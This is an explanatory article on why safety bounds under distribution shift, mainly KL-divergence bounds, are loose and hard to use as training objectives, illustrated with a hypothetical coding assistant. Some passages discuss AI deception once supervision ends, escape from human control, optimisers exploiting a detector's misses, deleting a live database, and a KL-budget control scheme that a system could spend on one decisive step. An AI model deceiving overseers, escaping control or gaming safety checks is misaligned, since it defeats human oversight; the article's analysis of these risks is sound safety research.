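# Why safety bounds under distribution shift are hard to turn into training algorithms

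## What does a safety bound under distribution shift promise?

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers train and test a machine-learning model and those in which people use it. Models tend to do worse after such a shift. For example, an image classifier that learned to recognize chairs and bikes from photographs may fail on paintings of them (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*). In a driving system or a hospital, a similar drop in performance can injure people.

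A safety bound under distribution shift is a theorem that gives a maximum rate at which a model can act harmfully in deployment, based on its harm rate in training and a measure of how far deployment lies from training. Researchers have proved many theorems of this kind, some in a few lines. Using one to train a safer model is much harder, and part of the difficulty is visible in the definitions.

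### Two distributions and a harm rate

The training distribution, P, is the probability distribution of the situations in which developers train and test the model. The deployment distribution, Q, is the probability distribution of the situations the model encounters in use. The harm function h(x) is the probability that the model acts harmfully in situation x. The expectation of h is its average over all situations, weighted by their probability. This expectation is the training harm rate, p, under P and the deployment harm rate, q, under Q.

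A harm function assumes some way of recognising harm. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes this assumption explicit. It describes an engineering assistant and a "catastrophe detector" that assesses whether an action will cause large-scale harm. The problem is to estimate the probability that the assistant triggers the detector on inputs from a given distribution. Developers need this probability because they can run the detector during training, but running it on every output afterwards would be too expensive.

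Suppose a coding assistant of that sort does something harmful, such as deleting a customer's live database, on one training task in a million and behaves well on all the others, so p = 0.000001. Its developers then release it, and users give it a different mix of tasks.

The density ratio r(x) records how many times more likely a situation is under Q than under P. If COBOL programs make up 1% of training tasks and 10% of deployment tasks, their density ratio is 10. The ratio connects the two harm rates exactly:

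q = average under P of r(x) × h(x)

Liu and colleagues describe importance reweighting, the training method built on this identity. It multiplies the loss on each training example by that example's density ratio, which gives an unbiased estimate of the loss in deployment. The identity holds only if the support of P, meaning the set of situations to which P gives any probability, includes everything that can happen under Q. Where Q extends beyond that support, the density ratio is infinite and reweighting cannot help, because there are no training examples to reweight.

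The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(Q||P), condenses all the density ratios into one number. It is the average under Q of the logarithm of r(x), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose that 99% of the assistant's training tasks are in Python and 1% in COBOL, that the deployment shares are 90% and 10%, and that nothing changes within either language. Then

KL(Q||P) = 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) = −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 nats.

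The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is infinite when something with positive probability under Q has zero probability under P. It is also not symmetric. Exchanging P and Q in this example changes it to 0.071 nats.

### When the right action changes

So far only the mix of tasks has moved. Statisticians call this covariate shift: the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same. In concept drift, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines it, the inputs keep their distribution and the relation between input and answer changes. (There is also label shift, in which the answers become more or less common while the inputs that go with each answer look as before.)

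Concept drift could occur for the coding assistant if requests to clear out old tables always concerned a test database in training but concerned a live one in deployment, with the same wording and attached files. Deleting the tables, which was right in training, would then be harmful. Every distance between input distributions would be zero because the inputs are unchanged, yet q would still go up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that familiar-looking inputs do not guarantee familiar conditions.

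We can fix the mathematics by counting the status of the database as part of the situation. The harm function is then the same in training and deployment, and the change appears as a difference between P and Q. But the distance between P and Q now depends on facts that the assistant never sees and that its developers may not have recorded.

The problem is more fundamental outside the support of P. Measuring how much the right answer has changed requires a right answer under P to compare with, and there is none for situations that never occur in training. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift can then take any value, which makes bounds containing it loose and impossible to estimate from samples. Plaut gives an example in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. A robot learns to make coffee on a worktop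 that only ever holds mugs and ingredients, but in deployment a vase is in the way. The training data don't determine whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral.

### The form of a bound

Theorems about distribution shift, Chen and Xia observe, usually limit the deployment error by the training error plus a measure of the shift. For harm rates:

q ≤ p + (a term that grows with the distance between P and Q)

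Many versions of the bound also include a term for changes in the right answer for a given input. In the classic results that *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects, this term is the lowest combined error that any single model achieves on the two distributions. If that error is large, no model does well on both, so a small distance between the input distributions does not help.

Other bounds transform p instead of adding to it. If no situation is more than M times as likely in deployment as in training, the identity above gives q ≤ M × p. With M = 10,000, the coding assistant's harm rate in deployment is at most 1%. The best-known bound, which uses the KL divergence, can take either form.

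A safety bound's guarantee depends on which two distributions its distance term compares. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) derives a bound in which a fine-tuned language model's harm rate is at most that of a reference model plus a square-root term in the KL divergence between the two models' outputs on the same prompts. Such a bound limits the damage fine-tuning can do, but it offers no protection when the prompts change.

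A bound of this type holds for every distribution Q within the stated distance of P. All distributions whose KL divergence from P is at most some chosen radius form a KL ball, and a KL bound covers even the worst member of the ball. The bound is a ceiling on the harm rate, and the actual rate may be far lower. A bound that only guarantees a harm rate of "at most 100%" is vacuous, because that is true of every model.

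### Certificates and training objectives

A developer might use such an inequality in two ways. The first is as a certificate for judging a finished model. The model stays fixed, someone measures p and supplies or assumes a distance, and the theorem gives a number that may justify releasing the model or withholding it.

*Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) turns the certificate round. Rather than choose a distance in advance, it fixes the worst performance that users would tolerate and looks for the smallest KL divergence that could push the system past it. Suppose users of the coding assistant would tolerate a harm rate of up to 1%. The cheapest way to reach that rate, in KL terms, is to make every harmful task ten thousand times as common and shrink all other tasks in proportion:

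KL(Q||P) = 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

That is a useful thing to know about a finished assistant. It does not tell anyone how to build a better one.

The other use is to train on the bound, adjusting the model to make its right-hand side small. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) gives the reasoning for a well-known algorithm. A bound limits the deployment error from above, so minimising the bound should be a good proxy for minimising the error. The algorithm trains a classifier on labelled training data while shaping its internal representation so that a second network cannot tell which distribution an example came from. This lowers the training error and the distance, but it leaves out the error of the best joint model, which, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* notes, one usually cannot measure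 without some labelled deployment data. If that error rises as the representation changes, the bound may end up no lower than it started.

A bound used as a training objective must meet requirements that a bound used only as a certificate need not. One is that developers can compute it from the data they have. Even a tight bound can't be used for training if it requires samples from the deployment distribution Q when nobody yet knows what users will ask.

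To guide training, a bound's distance term must change when the model changes. KL(Q||P) compares two distributions of tasks, so changing the assistant's weights doesn't change it unless the assistant's own actions influence which tasks come next. Adding the term weakens the guarantee, but for a fixed P and Q, minimising p plus a function of KL(Q||P) selects the same model as minimising p alone.

The bound must also still imply its guarantee after optimisation. The theorem concerns the true p, but training uses an estimate from a finite sample and an imperfect detector. An optimiser that lowers this estimate will also find models that happen to do well on that sample, or whose harmful actions the detector misses. Sienicki and Sienicki, following Manheim and Garrabrant, warn more generally that selection can favour measurement noise or move into regions where a measure no longer tracks its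 target. An estimate of the harm rate that was reasonable before training may therefore be too low afterwards.

### Is every safety failure a distribution shift?

Plaut's reason for stating safety in terms of P and Q is that when a system does something bad in deployment, a difference between the training and deployment environments is the likely cause. One hopes the system did nothing bad in training, since otherwise nobody should have deployed it. Plaut's examples include pneumonia detectors that learned from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on those of other hospitals, and a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk. The argument also covers deception, because the end of supervision is a distribution shift for an agent that behaves well only when supervised.

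Plaut also lists exceptions. Several agents may cause harm together even though each behaves safely alone. More important for bounds, a failure may occur in training but too rarely for anyone to notice. If the coding assistant handles ten million tasks drawn from P, its developers should expect about ten harmful actions even without any shift.

*Giving AIs safe motivations* gives a reason to doubt that wider testing can remove the shift for the most serious failures. Directly checking whether an advanced AI would turn down a real opportunity to escape human control requires giving it that opportunity, and a failed test may be catastrophic. Safe tests therefore leave such situations out, so they lie outside the support of P, where the KL divergence is infinite. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) proves that, under its own definition of harm, agents are certain to pursue harmful policies after some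 shifts if their objective depends only on what actually happens and not on what would have happened otherwise. Such agents can look safe in training, and the result holds even if developers retrain them.

A common complaint about distribution shift is that it explains too little. In *My understanding of the alignment problem*, Daniel Dewey names "high-level distribution shift" as one of two main ways training could produce harmful models, the other being "evaluation breakdown", in which the model already behaves badly in training and its evaluators cannot tell. A commenter, Richard, objects that everything in the real world shifts all the time, so the concept "doesn't narrow things down". He argues that if the agent caused no catastrophe in training, any later catastrophe counts as distribution shift by definition. He compares this to explaining dangerous human behaviour by saying that people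 now live in different places from their ancestors, which is true but ignores the role of human cognition. He also imagines a model that stays in one environment, grows more intelligent during training, and eventually realises that it could turn on its developers.

Dewey replies that yesterday's model behaving well never guaranteed that today's model would. Either today's model misbehaves in training and nobody recognises it, or the dangerous situation comes up in practice but did not come up in training. I think this is a fair answer to the counterexample.

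Sorting every failure into one of two categories does not yet identify which differences are dangerous, so it does not answer the complaint.

 

The LessWrong page *distributional shifts* adds that the worry would remain even if the mathematics involved no shift. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, never assumes that training and deployment data come from the same distribution, so strictly speaking nothing can shift. A malign hypothesis inside it could still give the same answers as a benign one until a wrong answer has serious consequences. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, argue that the term "out-of-distribution" is similarly loose. Its standard definition covers any difference in distribution, so researchers who rely on it may think they have made general progress when their results hold only for certain kinds of difference.

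A bound avoids part of the complaint because it specifies a particular distance and a particular number, but that number may not track danger. In their October 2026 paper, Sienicki and Sienicki state that there is "no general monotonic relationship between an unspecified distributional distance and catastrophe risk". They give no proof, but the coding assistant is an example. The move from Python towards COBOL measures 0.144 nats, and if harmful tasks are equally rare in both languages, the harm rate stays at one in a million. The move towards harmful tasks measures only 0.082 nats but multiplies the harm rate by ten thousand.

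Specifying the distance between the distributions does not solve this problem. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence and still differ by any chosen amount in their rare extremes. The proof starts from an exponential distribution and moves a tiny share of the probability, two parts in N, far out into the tail. If N is a million and the chosen gap is 10, an event that had a chance of about one in 22 billion now has a chance of at least two in a million, while the KL divergence is at most about 0.00003 nats. For a deployment of fixed size, a sufficiently pessimistic forecast still holds under this construction, and a valid bound is a forecast of that kind.

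## How is the KL bound derived, and how loose is it?

The KL bound relies on the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Because ln u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, the average of ln(R/Q) under Q is at most the average of R/Q − 1 under Q, for any distributions Q and R. The second average is at most zero because the probabilities in R sum to one. KL(Q||R) is the negative of the first average, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only when Q and R are the same.

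The derivation applies this fact to a distribution R that resembles P but gives extra weight to harmful situations.

### The Donsker-Varadhan inequality

Choose any number t above 0. Multiply the probability of each situation x under P by exp(t × h(x)), where h is the harm function, and divide the results by

Z(t) = average under P of exp(t × h(x))

so that they add up to one again. This gives the exponentially tilted version of P, written P_t. At t = 0 it would be P itself, and as t grows it moves towards the most harmful situations.

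The logarithm of the density ratio between P_t and P is t × h(x) − ln Z(t). Its average under Q is t × q − ln Z(t), because q is the average of h under Q. Measuring Q's divergence from P_t instead of from P therefore gives

KL(Q||P_t) = KL(Q||P) − t × q + ln Z(t).

The left side cannot be negative, so

q ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln Z(t)) / t.

This is the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. The deployment distribution affects the bound only through its KL divergence from P, because Z(t) depends only on P and the model.

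The inequality holds for every positive t, so we can choose the t that gives the lowest ceiling. Suppose the coding assistant, which does harm on one training task in a million, is deployed 1 nat from training. If each task either triggers harm or does not, Z(t) = 1 − p + p × exp(t). The ceiling is 100% at t = 1, 20% at t = 5 and 10.2% at t = 10. It reaches its minimum of 9.5% near t = 11.6, then rises to 16% at t = 15. The ceiling is high at small t because the first term, KL/t, is large, and it rises again at large t because Z(t) gives the rare harms more weight, which increases the second term.

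### The worst distribution in the ball

The derivation drops only the term KL(Q||P_t), which is zero when Q = P_t, so the inequality is then an equality. The optimised bound is therefore exact for the tilted distribution whose divergence from P equals the radius, and no tighter bound holds for the whole KL ball. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* looks for the smallest shift that pushes harm past a tolerated rate, and that shift is also an exponential tilt of P.

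At 1 nat, the tilted distribution for the coding assistant makes every harmful task about 95,000 times as common and every harmless task 9.5% rarer.

That worst case depends on how harm is spread over the training tasks as well as on p. Suppose the assistant had a one-in-a-million probability of doing harm on every task. Then ln Z(t) = 0.000001 × t, and the ceiling is 0.000001 + KL/t. As t grows, this falls towards one in a million for any finite KL divergence, which is correct because no change in the mix of tasks can make such an assistant more harmful. An assistant that always does harm on one task in a million, and never on the rest, has the same p but a ceiling of 9.5% at 1 nat. No other distribution of harm with the same p gives a higher ceiling.

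*Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* works out the case in which the cost of a task follows an exponential distribution, with many small losses and progressively fewer large ones. The KL divergence needed to multiply the average cost by k is k − 1 − ln k, so a shift of 1 nat can at most roughly triple it (k = 3.15). KL bounds are quite informative about such costs. They are much less informative when nearly all the harm comes from a few situations that are very rare under P, as with a catastrophic failure that developers have mostly trained away. If the costs have a heavier tail than any exponential distribution, Z(t) is infinite for every positive t and the inequality sets no limit.

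### The exact bound for yes-or-no harm

When every situation is either harmful or harmless, minimising over t leads to a simple formula. The deployment harm rate q can be no larger than the largest value that satisfies

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(Q||P).

The left side is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing on "harm" with probability q and the other with probability p. The formula also follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem that merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence. If we sort all tasks into two bins, harmful and harmless, the divergence between the binned distributions can't exceed the divergence between the full ones.

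The formula has no closed-form solution for q, but a computer can solve for it immediately. The last column of the table gives the ceiling from Pinsker's inequality, a cruder bound.

| KL(Q‖P) in nats | Highest q if p is one in a million | Highest q if p is one in a billion | Pinsker ceiling, p one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.08% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.68% | 22% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% | 71% |
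| 5 | 41% | 27% | vacuous |
| 13.82 | 100% | 70% | vacuous |

Even the first row is discouraging. A divergence of 0.01 nats is tiny, yet it allows the harm rate to rise almost 1,600-fold.

In the bottom row, at 13.82 nats, the bound first allows the assistant to do harm on every task. A lemma in *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains this figure. The paper's method restores safe behaviour in reasoning models by training each model on its own answers, after a filter has removed the unsafe ones. If the filter accepts a share α of the answers, any distribution confined to the accepted answers has a KL divergence from the original model of at least −ln α. The divergence equals −ln α when the accepted answers keep their old proportions. The same lemma applies to harmful tasks in place of accepted answers, so a deployment consisting only of tasks that the assistant gets wrong is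 at least −ln(0.000001) = 13.82 nats from training. Each tenfold reduction in p adds only 2.3 nats to this minimum, which is therefore 20.7 nats for an assistant that fails on one training task in a billion.

### Why a lower training harm rate hardly helps

Cutting p a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a billion, lowers the 1-nat ceiling only from 9.5% to 5.9%. A developer could therefore greatly improve the assistant's behaviour in training and see little improvement in the guarantee.

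The logarithm is responsible. The uncertainty of a coin flip is at most ln 2, so the exact formula implies a rougher one:

q ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

The training harm rate p enters the rougher ceiling only as ln(1/p), which is 13.8 for one in a million and 20.7 for one in a billion. Halving that ceiling requires squaring p, for example from one in a million to one in a trillion. Lowering the exact 1-nat ceiling to 1% would require a training harm rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which no test could confirm and no plausible amount of training would produce.

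A small KL divergence can be enough to make a rare event much more common. To explain why, *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* points to large deviations theory, which studies how quickly untypical averages become improbable as a sample grows. By Cramér's theorem, the chance that m draws from P have an average of at least y is roughly exp(−m × KL), where KL is the smallest divergence that would move the true average to y. For the coding assistant, reaching a harm rate of 1% takes 0.082 nats, so with m = 100 the theorem's leading term gives a chance of about one in 3,700. The actual chance of at least one harmful action in a hundred training tasks is about one in 10,000, and the difference is within the correction that the theorem allows. Such an action is quite unlikely to appear in the sample, but the KL divergence is small because it spreads that improbability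 over all hundred tasks.

### Pinsker's inequality

A simpler bound avoids choosing t for each case. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded quantities, states that if h always lies between 0 and 1 and averages p, then

ln Z(t) ≤ t × p + t²/8.

Putting this into the Donsker-Varadhan inequality gives q ≤ p + KL/t + t/8. The right side is smallest at t = √(8 × KL), where it becomes

q ≤ p + √(KL(Q||P)/2).

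The KL bound is Pinsker's inequality applied to harm rates. Harm can rise by at most the square root of half the KL divergence, whatever the harm function. This form is convenient for proofs, so square roots of the KL divergence appear throughout the literature, including in the fine-tuning bound of *Shape it Up!*.

Pinsker's inequality is convenient but very loose when harm is rare. For a harm with an original rate of one in a million, it gives an upper bound of 7.1% at 0.01 nats, while the exact bound is 0.16%. From 2 nats upwards it is vacuous. The looseness comes from the term t²/8, which allows for a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1. The variance of a one-in-a-million harm is only about 0.000001.

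One might try to repair this by putting in the true variance. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, do something like this for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They want a policy that still earns a good reward under the worst environment in a small KL ball, and they avoid searching for that environment by using an approximation. As the radius shrinks, the worst-case average falls below the ordinary one by

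√(2 × variance × radius)

plus an error proportional to the radius. Turned from lost reward to added harm, the formula reproduces Pinsker's square root exactly when the variance is 1/4.

For the coding assistant at 0.01 nats, the approximation gives a harm rate of 0.014%. This is about an eleventh of the correct ceiling, and the neglected error term makes up the rest. Wang and Zhang assume a small radius and a training environment that resembles deployment reasonably well, and they prove that their error shrinks with the radius. For a rare harm, however, the radius has to be small compared with p. At 0.00000001 nats the approximation is accurate to within a few per cent, but hardly any real change in the mix of tasks would be that slight. At larger radii the approximation is not an upper bound, so a developer who used it as a certificate could release an assistant with a much higher harm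 rate than the one certified.

Hoeffding's lemma does not cover quantities that have no maximum. Mroueh and Nitsure show in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the reward a language model gains over the model it started from is at most of the order of √KL, where KL measures how far the two models have diverged. This bound holds if the starting model's reward has sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme rewards are at least as rare as under a bell curve. A harm rate always meets this condition because it lies between 0 and 1, but measures with no maximum, such as money lost or people injured, may not.

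### Loose for the shift that occurs

The exact bound is tight for the tilted distribution. But there is no particular reason to expect real deployments to resemble that distribution, and for them the bound may be thousands of times too high.

If the move towards COBOL, at 0.144 nats, leaves the assistant's harm rate at one in a million, the exact bound still allows 1.7%, more than sixteen thousand times the true rate. It has to, because the number 0.144 contains no information about which tasks became more common. Somewhere at the same distance from P lies a distribution in which the growth went entirely to the harmful ones. (A bound that used the largest density ratio, which is 10 in this example, would give one in 100,000.)

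Gui, Barber and Ma (2024) show the same thing on real data in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*. They used a model that predicts a range for a wine's quality score, and they wanted the range to contain the true score 90% of the time. They calibrated the ranges on white wines and tested them on red wines. Ranges tuned on the white wines missed the true score more than 10% of the time. So did ranges corrected with an estimate of the density ratio, because the estimate was imperfect. They then tuned the ranges for the worst case in a KL ball, with the radius set to the estimated divergence between red and white wines. These ranges contained the true score well over 90% of the time, but only because they were extremely wide.

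I find this example more troubling for KL bounds than the artificial one because the radius was roughly right. Even a ball of the correct size contains many distributions that look nothing like the red wine data.

Gui and colleagues address this by adding information about the direction of the shift. They keep the KL ball but admit only distributions whose density ratio rises wherever the imperfect estimate rises. The resulting ranges met the 90% target without becoming much wider. However, the method requires some idea of which situations will become more common. In this case, the estimate came from unlabelled data on the target wines.

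How realistic the worst case is depends on what causes the shift. A new group of customers or a change in which programming languages are popular is unlikely to target the assistant's failures. But if an attacker finds a prompt that makes the assistant delete databases and shares it with others, the harmful tasks themselves become more common, which produces the tilted distribution or something close to it. The KL bound is therefore much less loose when the shift is driven by people looking for failures.

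### How KL adds up over steps

So far we have treated a situation as a single task with a single outcome. But an AI agent may take hundreds of steps in one task, reading files, running commands and reacting to the results. Small differences between training and deployment accumulate over these steps.

The chain rule describes how. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the successive steps. The KL divergence between two distributions of whole transcripts is

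KL(Q||P) = sum over steps i of the average under Q of KL(Q(x_i | earlier steps) || P(x_i | earlier steps)).

Each term compares what happens next in deployment with what would have happened next in training after the same history. The steps don't need to be independent. If every term is 0.01 nats, a transcript of 500 steps has a total divergence of 5 nats.

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example of such a sum for two hypothetical worlds in which a learner receives yes-or-no feedback. The worlds differ only on certain hard questions, where the probability of a "yes" is 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. Each hard question adds 4ε × atanh(2ε) nats, where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and all other questions add nothing. With ε = 0.035, the sum grows by about 0.01 nats per hard question. A step of 0.01 nats is therefore like swapping a coin that lands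 heads 46.5% of the time for one that lands heads 53.5% of the time, a difference that a developer would not notice in a handful of steps.

This accumulation weakens the guarantee considerably. If the probability of harm somewhere in a whole training transcript is one in a million, then 0.01 nats per step adds up to 5 nats after 500 steps, and the bound allows a harm probability of up to 41%. After 1,382 steps the total passes 13.82 nats and the bound allows 100%. These figures are optimistic because they hold the training harm rate fixed, while a longer transcript usually offers more chances to do harm. If the one-in-a-million rate applies to each step instead, the training harm rate for a 500-step transcript is about one in 2,000, and the upper bound at 5 nats rises to 73%.

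The sum matters when harm is measured over the whole transcript, as with the chance that an agent deletes the database at any point. But if 500 customers each bring one unrelated task, drawn from a distribution 0.01 nats from training, the upper bound on the harm rate per task remains 0.16%. The total of 5 nats then applies only to the chance that at least one of the 500 tasks causes harm.

Adding the per-step divergences before taking the square root also gives a tighter bound. Suppose each of 500 steps contributes 0.00001 nats. Pinsker's inequality allows an increase of 0.22 percentage points per step, which adds up to a vacuous 112 percentage points. Adding the divergences first gives 0.005 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then allows an increase of only 5 percentage points for the whole transcript.

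### A KL limit as a safety proposal

*To limit impact, limit KL-divergence*, a LessWrong post, applies this mathematics to controlling a powerful model. It proposes running a model of unknown safety alongside a weaker one that developers trust reasonably well, such as GPT-4. At each step, a rule blends the two models' output probabilities, using as much of the stronger model as possible while keeping the blend within a set KL divergence of the weaker one. Here P and Q are distributions of outputs instead of tasks, and the algebra is the same. By the data processing inequality, the outputs' effects on the world can't diverge more between the blend and the weaker model than the outputs themselves do, so capping the divergence of the outputs also caps the probability of catastrophe.

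The post calls the bounds on catastrophe "very weak" relative to the weaker, trusted model's own chance of causing one, and concludes that security measures that hold against that model may fail against the blend. In the table above, if the trusted model would cause a catastrophe with probability one in a million, a budget of 1 nat allows the blend a probability of 9.5%.

A comment on the page objects that even if the safe model had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of stabbing the commenter in the face, the KL penalty for doing so with certainty would be just the logarithm of a trillion, or 27.6 nats. A budget of 1 nat would still allow the probability to rise to 4.3%.

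The commenter would instead restrict the unknown model to the safe model's most likely actions, those that together make up 98% of its probability. The commenter argues that this rules out a deadly action if the safe model never gives it more than a 1% chance. The restriction works when a few actions have most of the probability, but it can fail when the safe model spreads its probability evenly over 200 actions, because a deadly action with a 0.5% chance may then be among the allowed actions.

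The post recommends keeping a KL budget across several rounds instead of adding up square roots, for the reason given above. It also considers letting the system decide how much of the budget to use on each token, or word fragment, it produces. The system could then see whether it had already taken an unlikely action and plan how to use the rest of the budget accordingly, a problem the author leaves open. A cap on the total covers any such plan, but it only gives the ceiling for the whole budget, and a system could save all of that budget for one decisive step.

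The cap also restricts useful behaviour, because the Donsker-Varadhan inequality holds for rewards as well as harms. The author tested this on a small sequence-prediction task with a reward between 0 and 5. When the trusted model was a pretrained predictor that confidently gave the wrong answers for the task, the highest reward attainable under the limits tested levelled off well below the maximum. With an untrained trusted model, the attainable reward approached the maximum, although the pretrained model did better under the tightest limits. But an untrained model is a poor safe reference, because it has no record of safe behaviour from which to estimate p.

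## Do other measures of distance give tighter bounds?

The KL divergence increases little when a rare kind of task becomes ten thousand times as common, because it averages the logarithms of probability ratios, and the natural logarithm of 10,000 is only 9.2. Measures that use the ratios themselves increase much more and give far tighter upper bounds on rare harms, but they require a developer to assume more about deployment.

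### Bounds on the density ratio itself

The strictest assumption caps the density ratio at M, which gives the bound q ≤ M × p. Gui and colleagues note that such caps are common in sensitivity analysis, in which statisticians ask how much unmeasured differences between groups could change a result. A cap of 10 limits the coding assistant's harm rate to one in 100,000. The same cap implies a KL divergence of at most ln 10 = 2.3 nats, but a developer who knew only the KL figure could only limit the harm rate to 20%.

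The chi-squared divergence lies between the two. It is the average of the density ratio under Q, minus one:

χ²(Q||P) = (average under Q of r(x)) − 1.

This is also the variance of r(x) under P, which leads to a bound in two steps. Because r(x) − 1 averages zero under P,

q − p = average under P of (r(x) − 1) × (h(x) − p).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. Therefore

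q ≤ p + √(χ²(Q||P) × variance of h under P).

When every task is either harmful or harmless, the variance is p × (1 − p). At a chi-squared divergence of 1, the assistant's ceiling is then 0.1%. This bound holds at every distance, unlike the variance approximation for small KL balls.

Both bounds also fall substantially when a developer improves the model. Cutting p by a factor of 100 lowers the bound from the cap by a factor of 100 and the chi-squared bound by a factor of 10, while a KL bound would hardly change.

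### Why these assumptions are harder to satisfy

How much a developer gains from using another measure of distance depends on the shift. In one shift, COBOL grows from 1% to 10% of the assistant's tasks, as before. In another, Fortran grows from one task in 100,000 to 5%. The training harm rate is one in a million.

| Measure | Size of COBOL shift | Ceiling on q | Size of Fortran shift | Ceiling on q |
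|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.144 nats | 1.7% | 0.377 nats | 3.9% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.818 | 0.09% | 250 | 1.6% |
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 0.001% | 5,000 | 0.5% |

The cap gives a bound about 1,700 times lower than the KL bound for COBOL, but only about eight times lower for Fortran. The Fortran shift may be harmless, but it gives one small group of tasks a very large ratio, and the bounds cannot distinguish that group from the harmful tasks.

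The 0.082-nat shift that raises the harm rate to 1% has a chi-squared divergence of 100 and a largest density ratio of 10,000. A chi-squared limit of 1 gives a low ceiling on the harm rate because it excludes that shift. The developer still needs a reason to believe the shift will not happen.

Data can seldom supply that reason. Suppose a type of task makes up one in a billion training tasks but one in 10,000 deployment tasks, a density ratio of 100,000. This type adds about 0.001 nats to the KL divergence but 10 to the chi-squared divergence. A developer who inspects 1,000 deployment tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no examples of it. If the type never occurs in training, all three measures are infinite. Developers can guarantee a cap much more easily when they construct Q themselves, as with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-rated fraction of a trusted model's actions.

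Long tasks weaken the cap most, because density ratios multiply over steps, while KL divergences add. If the coin that lands heads 46.5% of the time in training and 53.5% in deployment is tossed once per step, the largest ratio per step is 1.15, and after 99 steps the largest ratio for a whole transcript exceeds a million. If one in a million transcripts is harmful in training, the cap then no longer rules out every transcript being harmful in deployment. Even after 500 steps, the KL bound limits the share of harmful transcripts in deployment to 40%, and the chi-squared bound limits it to 13%.

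### A distance that tolerates new situations

Some measures stay finite when Q includes situations that P never produces. One is the Hellinger distance H, defined by

H² = 1 − (sum over all situations of √(P(x) × Q(x))).

The Hellinger distance, H, is 0 when two distributions agree and 1 when they have no situation in common. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, used it to bound a model's loss on any distribution within a chosen H of the training distribution. Their bound requires the mean and variance of the loss in training and a maximum possible loss, but no information about the model's internal workings. They could therefore apply it to large image classifiers, and they report the first non-vacuous certificate of this kind for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

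The theorem is much more useful for frequent errors than for rare harms. The COBOL shift has a Hellinger distance of 0.156. If a classifier errs on 15% of training images, a shift of that size gives a ceiling of 34% on its error rate after the shift, which a user might find informative. For the coding assistant, the ceiling is 4.9%, nearly three times the KL ceiling.

Better training would not bring the ceiling below H² × (2 − H²), or 4.8% in this case, which is the limit as p goes to zero. If Q may contain situations that P never produces, the assistant could fail in all of them without ever failing in training, and a bound based only on P and a Hellinger distance has to allow for this. To get a tighter bound, a developer needs to know something about how the model behaves in those situations.

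### Wasserstein distance and sensitivity

The Wasserstein distance W takes into account how far apart situations are as well as how likely they are. If the probability in P is a pile of sand to be rearranged into the shape of Q, W is the smallest average distance the sand can travel. When every deployment task is a slightly reworded training task, W is small, even though the KL divergence is infinite because none of the exact wordings occurred in training.

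A small W guarantees nothing by itself, since a slight rewording might turn a harmless task into a harmful one. The bound therefore needs a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the harm function can change per unit of distance. The proof pairs each deployment situation with the training situation that its probability came from. Within a pair, harm can increase by at most L times the distance between the two situations. Averaging over all pairs gives

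q ≤ p + L × W.

For the coding assistant, someone must first choose a distance between tasks. Suppose it is the share of words that differ, and that deployment tasks differ from training tasks by 1% of their words on average, so W = 0.01. Changing "test" to "live" in a 200-word request moves it by 0.005. If that change turns a harmless deletion into a harmful one, L is at least 200 and the bound allows a harm rate of 200%.

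A ceiling of one in 100,000 would require L to be at most 0.0009. Tasks are at most a distance of 1 apart, so the probability of harm could differ by at most 0.09 percentage points between any two tasks. A developer who could establish that would have little need for a bound on distribution shift. Unlike the chi-squared bound, this one also adds the same amount however small p is.

### A certificate from computable quantities

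Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, try to construct a Wasserstein bound in which a developer can check every term. They make three assumptions:

- The shift is a covariate shift, and the inputs move by a Wasserstein distance of at most ρ.
- The loss changes by at most L_ℓ per unit of change in the model's output.
- The model's output changes by at most L_f per unit of change in its input.

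Their risk-transfer inequality then states that

loss under Q ≤ loss under P + ρ × L_ℓ × L_f.

The constant L_ℓ follows from the choice of loss function. Software can calculate an upper limit for L_f from a network's weights by carrying bounds on each neuron's value through the layers, which takes computation proportional to the number of weights. The radius ρ is either the amount of shift the developer chooses to withstand or an upper confidence limit estimated from samples. Estimating it requires inputs from deployment, but not their labels.

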